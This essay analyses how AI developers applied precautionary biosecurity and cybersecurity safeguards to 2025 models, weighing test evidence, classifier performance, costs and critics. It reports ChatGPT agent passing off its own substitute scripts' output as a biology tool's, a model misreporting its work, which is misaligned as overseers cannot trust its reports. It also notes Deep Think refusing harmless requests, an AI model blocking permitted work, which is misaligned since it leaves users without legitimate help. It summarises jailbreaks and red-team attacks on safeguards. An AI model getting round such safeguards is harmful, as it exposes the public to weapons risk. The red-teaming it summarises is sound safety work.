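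None of this clearly shows a new level of ability, and *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* describes the results as similar to o3's. Outside testers provided better evidence of a change. Eight people from SecureBio used the helpful-only version and found it roughly equal to o3, except on tasks that required finding and combining many sources, where it did better. They thought this ability would be particularly useful to a malicious user.

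SecureBio's main figure for this comes from World-Class Biology, a set of questions that very few scientists can answer. The testers picked ten that require a thorough literature search and that o3 usually gets wrong. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. The sample is small, and a model with o3's average 15% chance of success on each question would still get four or more right about one time in twenty. Choosing questions that o3 usually gets wrong also biases the comparison against o3.

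The rest of SecureBio's results were mixed. On its virology test, ChatGPT agent answered the ten questions that o3 could handle and failed the fifteen that o3 could not. On two other question sets, its behaviour seemed to change midway through testing. It began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of working through many steps, and its scores fell below o3's. It completed a DNA design task almost perfectly and partly succeeded on a task about acquiring a pathogen, getting past an error that had stopped earlier models. When it could not install a biological design tool, it wrote substitute scripts and passed off their output as the tool's.

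OpenAI also gave seven biosafety and biosecurity experts three to five hours each with the helpful-only version. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. It came close to a subject-matter expert on questions of knowledge and troubleshooting, but was weaker when it had to carry out tasks itself. The experts expected it to be most useful to graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, who already have laboratory experience. Someone without that experience would still need practical skill and judgement, and some of the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. The experts were most concerned about a resourceful novice who kept trying.

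That is fairly close to the High threshold, which concerns novices with basic training, but the experts only gave opinions, and nobody measured what such a novice could do. For the Critical threshold, specialists from Signature Science checked whether the model could help design new threats and rated none of its attempts as Critical.

OpenAI based its decision on the argument that its previous models had already been "on the cusp" of High, and that a series of minor improvements could push a model over the threshold. This reasoning is sensible, because a company that asks only whether each model is much better than the last may never identify the release that crossed the threshold. It also means that no single test result triggered the safeguards. OpenAI could have made the same argument about o3 in April, and the published scores do not show why it became persuasive in July.

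### The study of novices

OpenAI ran a study of novices using ChatGPT agent with its safeguards in place. A contractor recruited people with backgrounds in STEM fields other than biology. Participants had at least a day to get used to ChatGPT agent, then took two 60-minute quizzes, each with 10 to 15 long-answer questions. They could use search engines and other ordinary resources for both quizzes, and ChatGPT agent for one of them. The quizzes covered abrin, a plant toxin, and anthrax.

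| Quiz | Without ChatGPT agent | With ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3% (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9% (48 people) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4% (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7% (33 people) |

The "±" figures are 95% confidence intervals. OpenAI had chosen the size of the study to detect an effect of 0.6 on a scale called Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores:

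d = (m₁ − m₀) / s

OpenAI then tested whether the true effect was larger than 0.6 and got p-values of 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax. If the true effect had been exactly 0.6, a study like this would have shown a bigger difference than the observed one about 95% of the time for abrin and 99% of the time for anthrax. These results support OpenAI's conclusion that the product had no large effect on the scores.

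The results do not rule out a smaller effect. People with ChatGPT agent scored 5.8 points higher than the control group on the abrin quiz, and combining the two published intervals gives a range of roughly −3 to +15 points for that difference. A 15-point difference would put their score a third above the control group's. For anthrax, the range is about −13 to +11 points.

The bigger limitation is that the High classification concerns what a model can do without safeguards, but OpenAI's study tested a model with them. A flat result could mean either that the model had little help to offer or that the filters blocked it, and the scores are not enough to tell which. Anthropic had given participants in its planning trial a model without safeguards. OpenAI appropriately presented its study as a test of its safeguards, but it reported no comparable trial of novices using the model without them.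 Although OpenAI's study had far more participants than Anthropic's, it therefore did not provide the evidence that would have settled the classification.

### The safeguards on ChatGPT agent

OpenAI trained the model to refuse all help with weapons and to withhold detailed, actionable answers on biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. It also added two automated checks that cover all of the product's traffic. A fast classifier flags anything related to biology and passes it to a slower reasoning model, which determines whether the user may see the response.

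In testing, the fast classifier caught 96% of biology-related material, but about a quarter of what it flagged was not about biology. The reasoning model caught 84% of the dangerous content in a set of deliberately difficult examples, and about 35% of what it flagged there was acceptable. OpenAI accepted these false alarms in order to miss less, and acknowledged that the system would sometimes block safe uses. The company was building a programme to give vetted researchers fuller answers.

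Human reviewers can ban users and, in extreme cases, OpenAI may report them to the police. OpenAI also pays for reports of universal jailbreaks through a bug bounty. It wrote that it had additional controls against theft of the helpful-only version, but described its security in much the same general terms as in June. Anthropic had published considerably more about what it changed to protect the weights of Claude Opus 4.

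Sixteen testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety attacked an early version of ChatGPT agent and made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI fixed these or decided on review that the content was allowed. The research organisation FAR.AI spent 40 hours testing the system and found three partial weaknesses. It warned that the safeguards depended heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, so a single failure there could matter a great deal. But it considered ChatGPT agent more resistant than comparable models it had tested.

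The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the product, and OpenAI patched all seven. The institute had unusual access, including to the reasoning of OpenAI's monitor and the text of its policies. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* calls this the first known case of a government body directly making a model safer. This work is probably the clearest practical benefit of the High designation, since without it there would have been less reason to attack these safeguards so thoroughly before launch.

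### What OpenAI's staff said, and how it classified GPT-5

Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, defended the decision in a social media post. In *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development*, Nolan (2025) quotes him as writing that the company "can't say for sure" that the model could enable a novice to cause severe harm, but that releasing it without comprehensive protections would have been "deeply irresponsible". The idea that models only repeat what a search engine would find "may have been true in 2024", he added, but was "definitely not true today".

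In a post reproduced in *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, the safety researcher Keren Gu wrote that OpenAI classifies a model as High if, before any safety controls, it could significantly lower the barriers to biological misuse, "even if risk isn't certain". The quoted clause is not in the Preparedness Framework and is much closer to Anthropic's rule for doubtful cases. Gu added that safeguards had become "an operational requirement" for ChatGPT agent and for more capable models after it.

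A precautionary designation is easy to misread. Nolan reported Barak's and Gu's caveats accurately, but also wrote that the High classification means the model can provide novices with meaningful assistance, a finding OpenAI had declined to make.

Three weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5 and gave the High designation to gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons at length before it answers. The introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) again says that OpenAI had no definitive evidence and was taking a precautionary approach. In the biology chapter, however, OpenAI writes that the model "remains on the cusp" of the capability and that it is treating the model as High "primarily to ensure organizational readiness for future updates".

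In July, OpenAI argued that small improvements could take a model past a capability threshold if it was already just below it. In August, the company described its new flagship model as still just below the threshold. SecureBio's scores are consistent with that description. The human experts used for comparison answered questions chosen to match their specialities.

| SecureBio test | GPT-5 (thinking) | o3 | Grok 4 | Human experts |
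|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology, with images | 41.4% | 42.0% | Not reported | 22.6% |
| Virology, text only | 46.0% | 44.8% | 45.8% | Not reported |
| Human pathogens | 53.7% | 58.3% | 51.4% | 30.8% |
| Molecular biology | 48.0% | 49.2% | 51.7% | 32.4% |
| World-Class Biology | 47.6% | 44.1% | 37.4% | Not reported |

GPT-5 performed about as well as o3, which OpenAI had released in April as below High. It also scored only one point higher than o3 on a new OpenAI test of repairing unpublished laboratory protocols, and lower than o3 on the tacit-knowledge questions. If OpenAI had decided by scores alone, it would have had to place both models on the same side of the High threshold. OpenAI's readiness had changed, and perhaps also its view of how much doubt it could tolerate.

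"Organizational readiness" is a reasonable argument for applying safeguards to a whole generation of models, though it has little to do with any one model's test results. A company that switches safeguards on and off between similar models would confuse its staff and users and would learn less about how the filters perform. OpenAI kept the designation for the later coding models GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 77% on the tacit-knowledge questions, close to the expert consensus of 80%, so the gap that had made the cases uncertain was narrowing.

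### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google DeepMind published its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* on 1 August 2025. Deep Think is a version of Gemini 2.5 that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel before it answers. Google DeepMind ran a full set of safety tests on Deep Think because it differed so much from the Gemini 2.5 Pro models the company had already evaluated.

To assess Deep Think on biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google DeepMind began with multiple-choice questions. These came from an earlier version of SecureBio's virology test, three parts of FutureHouse's LAB-Bench, and the biology and chemistry questions in a public benchmark of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. The testers shuffled the answer choices over 100 runs and averaged the results so that the position of the right answer would not help the model. Deep Think outscored the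 next best Gemini model on every benchmark.

These tests are meant to show that a model is below the Critical Capability Level (CCL), so Deep Think's high scores weakened the evidence that it was below that level but did not show that it had reached it.

The open-ended questions covered biology, radiology and nuclear topics, and ranged from those a layperson might ask to those only a specialist with years of experience could answer. Experts judged how accurate, complete and actionable the answers were. Deep Think often gave more detail than earlier models and was sometimes more accurate. In some areas its answers were potentially usable, but it did not consistently help with all the difficult steps an attacker would have to complete.

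Google DeepMind then had eight internal and seven external experts work through specific scenarios as attackers with few resources. Afterwards, it asked them how much the model would raise the chance of a successful attack and how much time it would save. They disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed in the first place, but estimated that the model gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process. The company cited this exercise and the model's general capabilities as the main reasons for concluding that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for CBRN Uplift Level 1.

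In the first important case, the alert threshold was closer to an expert judgment than to the fixed score that the framework's description of early warning tests might suggest. Google DeepMind published no number for the threshold and withheld its attack scenarios to prevent misuse, so outsiders cannot tell how near the model came to the CCL. Interim results from independent testers were mixed. Deep Think was better at planning and sometimes gave usable technical help, but it also made errors that only an expert would notice.

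Google DeepMind wrote under "CCL reached?" that it needed more evaluation to tell. It said it was taking a precautionary approach because it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the level, the same reason Anthropic had given in May. It added measures to stop the model from giving dangerous answers and limited how much a person could use it. Automated systems review past conversations, and people, including weapons specialists, check those that look suspicious. The company can close abusive accounts. It argued in an internal safety case that these measures dealt with the risks it had found, and its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the case before launch.

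Google DeepMind thus did more than its framework clearly required after an alert. The safeguards also let it release Deep Think while it was still investigating whether the model had reached the critical capability level. At all three companies, precautionary activation let the developer launch sooner than it could have if it had to resolve the uncertainty first.

Precaution also required less work from Google DeepMind than from Anthropic, because Google DeepMind already met the security level that its framework recommended for this CCL and had no new security work to do. Deep Think did 9.9% worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro at following instructions while remaining safe, and it sometimes refused harmless requests, although Google DeepMind did not attribute this to the new weapons safeguards.

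### Cyber warnings that did not bring the higher tier

Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached Google DeepMind's alert threshold for the Cyber Uplift Level 1 CCL, and Deep Think reached it too. A model reaches this CCL if it significantly assists with high-impact attacks and cuts their cost by a factor of ten or more. This time the company found that neither model had reached the CCL.

Most of Google DeepMind's cybersecurity tests of Deep Think were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated system and retrieve hidden information. Deep Think solved 73 of 76 easy exercises, all 13 medium ones and 3 of 13 hard ones. On a second set, focused on the skills used in real attacks, it solved 6 of 8 easy challenges, 17 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones. Google DeepMind gave most weight to the failures on hard challenges, which it considers most like real attacks. It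 deployed some mitigations, which it did not describe, and continued to test the model more often than usual.

Google DeepMind could reach a firmer conclusion about cyberattacks than about biology partly because it had harder tests, since a model can attack a simulated network without hurting anyone. Still, the company admitted that the first set of exercises could not rule out Cyber Uplift Level 1, because a model might help people with parts of an attack that the exercises leave out. It based its judgement of "not reached" on the skills tests and on experts' reading of the model's attempts.

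OpenAI reported in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that its models' score on capture-the-flag exercises rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. Much of the gain came from "compaction", which lets a model condense its earlier work and continue a task too long to fit in its memory.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also did well in OpenAI's simulated networks. It passed six of the eight scenarios with results in the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), partly solved another and failed the most sophisticated one. GPT-5 had failed all four it attempted. But the security company Irregular found the new model similar to GPT-5 or slightly weaker, and the model solved none of Irregular's six hard challenges. Irregular's results may understate the model's abilities because the company could not make full use of compaction.

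OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended against classifying GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI explained that a High model would have to find advanced vulnerabilities, run an attack from start to finish, and do so consistently. OpenAI used one test for each skill and regarded excellent results on all three as "necessary but not sufficient", because the exercises were simpler than real networks and had no defenders. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell short on consistency. The group also asked for harder tests and faster work on safeguards.

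This reverses the burden of proof that OpenAI had used in biology. ChatGPT agent also fell short of expert baselines on some biology tests, which OpenAI also considered imperfect stand-ins for the real task, but OpenAI still applied the High safeguards without definitive evidence. In cybersecurity, it kept the model below High because it did not have sufficient evidence. If OpenAI had applied its November reasoning to ChatGPT agent in July, the agent would probably have stayed below High as well.

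OpenAI did not explain the difference directly. One likely reason is that an engineered pandemic could be far worse than most cyberattacks. Another is that strict filters would hinder people who repair vulnerabilities, since, as OpenAI noted, attackers and defenders often make very similar requests. The model still had some protection, because OpenAI had trained it to refuse requests for malicious software and was expanding its monitoring.

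On 10 December, OpenAI wrote that it was "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach" High in cybersecurity. This fell short of the precautionary approach because it committed OpenAI to prepare for the High tier but not yet to apply it. Eight days later the company released GPT-5.2-Codex, its best model so far at professional-level capture-the-flag exercises. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group and the company's leaders again found that it lacked the consistency required for High, though OpenAI expected its models to cross the threshold soon.

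### xAI and Meta

xAI released Grok 4 about a week before ChatGPT agent and published no safety information with it. Transformer reports that outside testers then got the model to give detailed instructions for making two nerve agents. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities but had not published the results. Barak called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". On most of SecureBio's tests, Grok 4 scored about as well as GPT-5, so xAI had a model of similar biological ability and gave the public no account of whether it thought special safeguards necessary.

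Meta was still releasing powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A developer cannot enforce filters on copies that other people run, or recall them, so most of the measures that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted that summer would not work for these models. OpenAI faced the same problem with its own open-weight model and in July postponed its release to run more safety tests.

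### The cases compared

That postponement is the only safety-related delay OpenAI announced around these launches, and it concerned a different model. None of the three companies reported holding back any of the models below.

| Case (2025) | Domain | What the developer measured | What stayed unknown | What it switched on | Release delayed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May | CBRN, mainly biology | Planning trial (2.53 times uplift), virology tasks, expert questioning | Whether the model had passed CBRN-3 | ASL-3 filters, monitoring and weight security | No delay reported |
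| ChatGPT agent, July | Biology and chemistry | Question sets, SecureBio tests, expert ratings, novice quizzes with safeguards on | Whether the unguarded model could meaningfully help a novice | High safeguards: refusal training, two-stage filter, bans, security controls | No delay reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August | CBRN | Multiple-choice and open-ended questions, exercises with 15 experts | Whether the model had reached CBRN Uplift Level 1 | Filters, usage limits, monitoring, internal safety case; security already sufficient | No delay reported |
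| GPT-5 (thinking), August | Biology and chemistry | Question sets, SecureBio tests | Whether the model, still "on the cusp", could meaningfully help a novice | High safeguards, much like those on ChatGPT agent | No delay reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think | Cybersecurity | Capture-the-flag exercises, skills tests | How much they would help people with untested parts of an attack; CCL judged "not reached" | Unspecified mitigations, more frequent testing | No delay reported |
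| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex, November and December | Cybersecurity | Capture-the-flag exercises, web vulnerabilities, simulated networks | How they would do against defended real networks; judged below High | Refusal training and expanded monitoring, but not the High tier | No delay reported |

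## The dispute over whether the safeguards came before the evidence

All three companies had said they were acting without proof, and from the summer of 2025 commentators disagreed about how much credit they deserved for it. Some thought the companies had shown how a safety policy should work. Others replied that the safeguards had been too small a burden to prove much, that the companies had decided for themselves when their rules applied, or that they had exaggerated the danger.

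### Three meanings of "evidence"

People in this dispute use "evidence" to mean three things. It can mean rising scores on proxy tests, which are question sets and written exercises that stand in for real work on a weapon. It can mean proof that a model has crossed a capability threshold, so that a novice could get much further with its help. Or it can mean harm in the world, such as an attack in which somebody relied on a model.

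The 2025 activations came after test scores had risen. Claude Opus 4 had clearly outperformed its predecessor. OpenAI's o3, released three months before ChatGPT agent, had already beaten 94% of expert virologists at troubleshooting laboratory problems, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* But when the companies activated the safeguards, none had proof that its model was over the threshold, and nobody knew of a biological attack carried out with AI.

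There may never be enough evidence of harm to settle much. Steph Batalis, a research fellow at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, whereas researchers can study a huge number of cyberattacks. With so few cases, it is hard to tell whether a lack of knowledge, which a model might supply, or something else keeps people from carrying out biological attacks.

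### Whether the biology tests measure real risk

Three weeks after Claude Opus 4 launched, Epoch AI published *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review of the biology tests at eight AI companies. Ho and Berg found that automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models had quickly reached or passed expert level on most of the public question sets.

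Some of these question sets are much better than others. Ho and Berg trusted SecureBio's virology test most, because it covers practical laboratory know-how that is hard to find online. They had less faith in FutureHouse's protocol questions, which ask models to find errors deliberately added to published protocols, because a real attacker could look up the correct version. They compared the public benchmark on weapons of mass destruction to a science quiz.

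They also thought Anthropic was probably mistaken to call the virology test saturated. Claude had passed the expert average, but the best score by any model was o3's 43.8%, which left plenty of room to tell better models from worse ones.

Outsiders could say even less about the companies' private tests. In Anthropic's planning trial, people without a model averaged 25%, and the company's threshold for significant additional risk was a fivefold uplift. Ho and Berg pointed out that a fivefold uplift would require a score of 125%. Anthropic did not publish the range of possible scores, but if the maximum was 100%, the largest measurable uplift was fourfold. In that case, the trial could still have ruled the capability out, but no model could have reached the threshold, however dangerous it was.

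Anthropic was nevertheless the most open of the eight companies. Ho and Berg counted ten biology evaluations for Claude Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and found that only Anthropic gave risk thresholds for particular tests. They found no information from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek on whether they had run such tests on their released models. OpenAI's o4-mini was broadly as capable as Claude Opus 4, but nobody knew how it would have done in Anthropic's trial.

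The tests also did not measure what sceptics consider the main obstacles, hands-on skill and access to a laboratory. Ho and Berg suspected that sceptics overrate hands-on skill, since expert virologists do not seem to rank it far above other difficulties, and they noted that many people already have laboratory access. But they accepted that a written test could not answer either objection. Even a laboratory study could overstate the help a model gives if the task were too easy or the organisers supplied equipment that an attacker would struggle to get. It could also understate that help if participants had less time and determination than a real attacker.

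They concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but that Anthropic was still "largely justified" in applying ASL-3. These conclusions are consistent because a test too weak to show that a model is dangerous is usually also too weak to show that it is safe. A company that must show safety to keep only its old safeguards therefore has to add new ones when its tests are poor.

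Once models do well on all the easy tests, a rule of this kind will keep requiring safeguards until somebody builds a harder test, whether or not the models are dangerous. The May decision therefore reflects both Claude Opus 4 itself and the state of testing.

### The argument for acting first

Waiting for proof could take a long time. Anthropic observed in May 2025 that the closer a model comes to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether it has crossed it. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) thought the gap was growing between what testing could demonstrate about a system and what the system could do in practice. They added that the problem is worse in biology, because biological data are uncertain and laboratory results vary from place to place.

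If a company waits for evidence of danger before adding safeguards, its customers will be using the model during testing. Waiting also risks the release of a virus, which cannot be undone, whereas the company can later remove a safeguard that turns out to be unnecessary. Requiring evidence that the model is safe addresses both problems, because the company only has to recognise that it lacks this evidence before adding safeguards.

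The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, took this side. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran praised OpenAI for choosing the High classification without definitive evidence and recommended the approach to other developers. Teran was more cautious about the safeguards, writing that it remained to be seen how well they would resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet researchers who wanted fuller access, and how quickly it could catch someone with bad intentions.

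Anthropic later counted the episode as a success. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, its announcement of the February 2026 rewrite, says that the old policy had pushed the company to build better classifiers and that ASL-3 "did prove feasible", though some of its other hopes for the policy had not come true.

The cases show that a company can add safeguards before there is proof they are needed, but they are weaker evidence that a written rule can make it do so. Anthropic had such a rule but chose ASL-3 before the rule required it, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind acted without one, so the credit belongs mainly to the people who made the decisions rather than to the policies.

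### Cheap safeguards and costly ones

The activations would be stronger evidence if they had cost the companies more. The companies had built most of the safeguards in advance and aimed them at a narrow range of requests, and none of the three companies reported stopping any of these launches. Jared Kaplan saw the low cost as a selling point, telling Perrigo that if Anthropic could constrain itself without an economic hit, the example might improve safety practices across the industry. A sceptic can answer that accepting a small cost does not show how a company would respond to a large one.

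Anthropic's policy did include expensive steps. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), if Anthropic needed ASL-3 safeguards and did not have them ready, it would begin with stopgaps, such as blocking some answers or switching users to a weaker model for certain subjects. Among the stopgaps that were safe enough, it would choose those that customers would notice least. If no stopgap was good enough, it would withdraw the model, or delete the weights if it could not secure them. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until Anthropic's security met the standard. Anthropic expected to need these stronger restrictions only rarely, and it did not use them when it launched Claude Opus 4.

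The best reply is that the policy's triggers were meant to make a company prepare, so a trigger that does this has worked before its conditions are met. This is a fair defence of the policy, but it applies only to safeguards that a company can build in time.

A simple calculation shows how much the cost matters. Let p be the probability that a model has the dangerous capability, C the cost of acting, and B the harm that acting would avert if the capability is present. Acting costs C either way and saves B with probability p, so on average it pays when

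pB > C, or equivalently p > C/B

In a hypothetical case where B is $10 billion, a $50 million safeguard is worth adding if p is above 0.5%, while a $5 billion pause is worth it only if p is above 50%. An adviser who puts p at 2% and another who puts it at 40% would both add the safeguard and reject the pause, so they don't need to settle their disagreement. If a third adviser put p at 60%, the company would have to find out who was right before deciding on the pause.

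The same figures give the value of finding out. Suppose p is 10% and somebody offers the company a perfect test.

- **For the safeguard**, a company without the test would act anyway and pay $50 million. With the test it would pay only when the capability was present, which averages $5 million. The test is worth $45 million.
- **For the pause**, a company without the test would carry on and face an expected loss of $1 billion. With the test it would pause only when it had to, at an average cost of $500 million. The test is worth $500 million.

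Better evidence is worth about eleven times as much to a company considering the pause, which helps explain why Anthropic could leave the status of Claude Opus 4 unsettled. A company thinking about stopping work on a model, as OpenAI did with part of its work on Astra in August 2026, has much more reason to want an answer.

The calculation has serious weaknesses, which the next table illustrates with more invented figures.

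| Invented case | Cost of acting (C) | Harm averted (B) | Acting pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | $50 million | $10 billion | 0.5% |
| Pause | $5 billion | $10 billion | 50% |
| Safeguard that also costs outside researchers $150 million | $200 million | $10 billion | 2% |
| Safeguard, if nine in ten attackers would switch to a rival's model | $50 million | $1 billion | 5% |
| Pause, if nine in ten attackers would switch to a rival's model | $5 billion | $1 billion | Never |

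The most basic weakness is that nobody knows p. None of the companies published an estimate, and Anthropic acknowledged that its staff debate how large the risk is and whether they can meaningfully estimate it. B is also hard to estimate, because it depends on how many people would attempt an attack. The United States produces nearly 10,000 new PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, as Transformer points out, and hardly anyone with that training has ever tried. Someone who thinks attempts are extremely rare can reasonably put B far below $10 billion, which makes even a cheap safeguard harder to justify.

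Safeguards also affect people outside the company. A developer sees its computing bills and the customers it loses, but scientists lose work when it blocks their questions. In August 2026, The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* reported that Anthropic's top model, Claude Fable 5, still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a different model, so researchers and drug developers could not yet use it for professional work. Anthropic planned to give vetted researchers access. An attack would also mostly harm people outside the company, so a company that counted only its own losses would activate safeguards too rarely.

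A precaution averts less harm if attackers can get the same help from a rival that has taken none. As that benefit shrinks, burdensome measures stop being justified long before light ones do. In the invented case, the safeguard is still worthwhile at 5%, but the burden of the pause outweighs all the harm it would avert. All three policies allowed a company to relax its requirements when competitors did less, and that permission would matter most for the burdensome requirements.

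### How much the companies decided for themselves

OpenAI's July decision is the easiest to attack as arbitrary. ChatGPT agent scored much like o3 on OpenAI's own biology tests, yet OpenAI had released o3 in April without a High rating. OpenAI never explained why o3, which outperformed most virologists, could not meaningfully help a novice. Either o3 already had the capability and the full safeguards arrived three months late, or it did not and the scores give little reason to think that ChatGPT agent had acquired it.

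OpenAI can partly answer the criticism by pointing to SecureBio's finding that the new model was better at combining sources, and to the early safeguards OpenAI had already put on o3. But its framework also allowed its leaders to make the opposite decision.

Epoch AI's review makes that freedom to use judgement easier to defend, because no existing test was reliable enough to trigger a company's safeguards automatically. In biology, the companies also mostly used their judgement to add protection. The objection is that the same freedom lets companies hold off on safeguards, as when OpenAI required much stronger evidence before it would apply the High tier to cybersecurity. Outsiders can learn something about the people in charge that year from a run of cautious decisions, but they can infer less about which safeguards the next borderline model will get.

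Critics of Anthropic concentrated on two changes to its commitments. The first concerned ASL-4, the tier above the one Anthropic was applying. In its 2023 policy, the company promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. On the day Claude Opus 4 came out, the journalist Garrison Lovely wrote that Anthropic had dropped the promise. A spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, made seven months before the launch (Lovely 2025, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*).

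After the article appeared, Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. That is correct, and the company had tested Claude Opus 4 against them. But the 2023 promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests to show when a model was nearing a threshold, and Lovely could not find these in the policy. Version 2.2 also left the details of the ASL-4 safeguards to "a future update". Anthropic's main page of past versions did not mention that the company had dropped part of the promise, although a marked-up document linked from that page did.

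Lovely asked what a commitment means if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. The spokesperson rejected the premise, saying that the board of directors must approve every change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to hold the company to account. This process makes changes slower and more deliberate, but it doesn't make the commitments binding, because everyone who approves a change belongs to Anthropic's own governance.

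Lovely's charge is weaker against the May 2025 decision. A commenter on the article noted that Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model without having determined that it was one, so the company may not have broken even the original wording. The precautionary label also benefited Anthropic by letting it apply a tier's safeguards without formally admitting that a model had reached that tier.

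The other change, which widened the exclusion of insiders from the ASL-3 security standard, came only eight days before the launch. Anthropic calls this "a minor revision". Critics replied that the exclusion could cover a large share of the technical staff, and that hackers often get in by taking over an employee's account. They suspected that Anthropic had weakened the standard because it could not meet the old one in time.

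Nobody outside the company can confirm or dismiss that suspicion, because Anthropic has not published how many employees the exclusion covers or whether its security would have met the earlier standard. The timing is the strongest argument against leaving such standards to a company's discretion, because a standard that a company can edit a week before it applies is a weak constraint, even if this edit was harmless.

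Anthropic made a comparable change in 2026 to its separate threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. That threshold had covered models that could "significantly help" an attacker. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that it now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic judged that its models might give significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold. The company said it made the change to track the danger it had in mind more closely. That may well be true, but the revision also raised the threshold as models were approaching it.

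### Whether the companies exaggerated the danger

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture here means using fear of AI to win rules that suit Anthropic and burden its smaller competitors. Sacks also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups.

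Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, found the attack "perplexing" and said that the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The investor Reid Hoffman also defended Anthropic. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, adds that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, rebutted the claims and aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance. By August 2026, Sacks had left his White House post but was still making the charge, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

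Sacks was talking about Anthropic's lobbying, not ASL-3, and a motive would not show that the test results were wrong. It is also hard to see how the May decision served the purpose he described, because Anthropic's safeguards applied only to Anthropic, and two competitors less known for alarm reached similar conclusions within eleven weeks. Ho and Berg saw the opposite incentive, because a company that finds a dangerous capability has to add safeguards that slow it down.

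The trade press raised a milder version of the suspicion. The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* concluded from a close reading of the system card that the risks remained low, and remarked that a cynic might see marketing value in the warnings. One of its main quotations is Anthropic's description of both new models as far from being able to speed up the computational side of pathogen design. That description supports the case against ASL-4, which is about helping experts, but has little bearing on whether Claude Opus 4 could help a novice with known methods. The Stack made a stronger point when it noted the critical errors that both models still made.

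Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes at George Mason University, makes the most substantial case that the danger is exaggerated. She argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that experts have predicted since the 1980s that each new technology would put these weapons within reach of amateurs, and that each time they have overestimated how much written instructions help. When the Soviet Union sent its anthrax weapon to a factory in Kazakhstan for production, the staff received detailed protocols and samples but still needed five years to produce it. They succeeded only after scientists from the original institute came to work with them.

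On this view, much of the necessary knowledge belongs to teams and organisations, and no individual can write it down. A chatbot can't pass it on, and a novice can't tell when the chatbot is wrong. Turning an agent into a weapon also takes further stages, each of which requires other skills and can ruin the earlier work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants regulators to start from observations of what scientists manage to do with AI rather than from worst cases, and to rely more on export controls and inspections.

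In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that relying on unwritten knowledge as a barrier creates a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. One success in chemistry doesn't show that biology is as forgiving, but it does show that a determined individual can get further than experts might expect. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told the publication Transformer that some "tacit" knowledge may just be a large number of scattered facts that people need years of experience to bring together, in which case a language model could supply it.

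The historical comparison is also imperfect. The Soviet factory was trying to make a weapon for a state, whereas Anthropic worries most about a virus that could spread far beyond its first target. The company says cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have removed some of the material obstacles to making one. It describes the danger as unlikely but very severe, and says its aim is "not alarmism".

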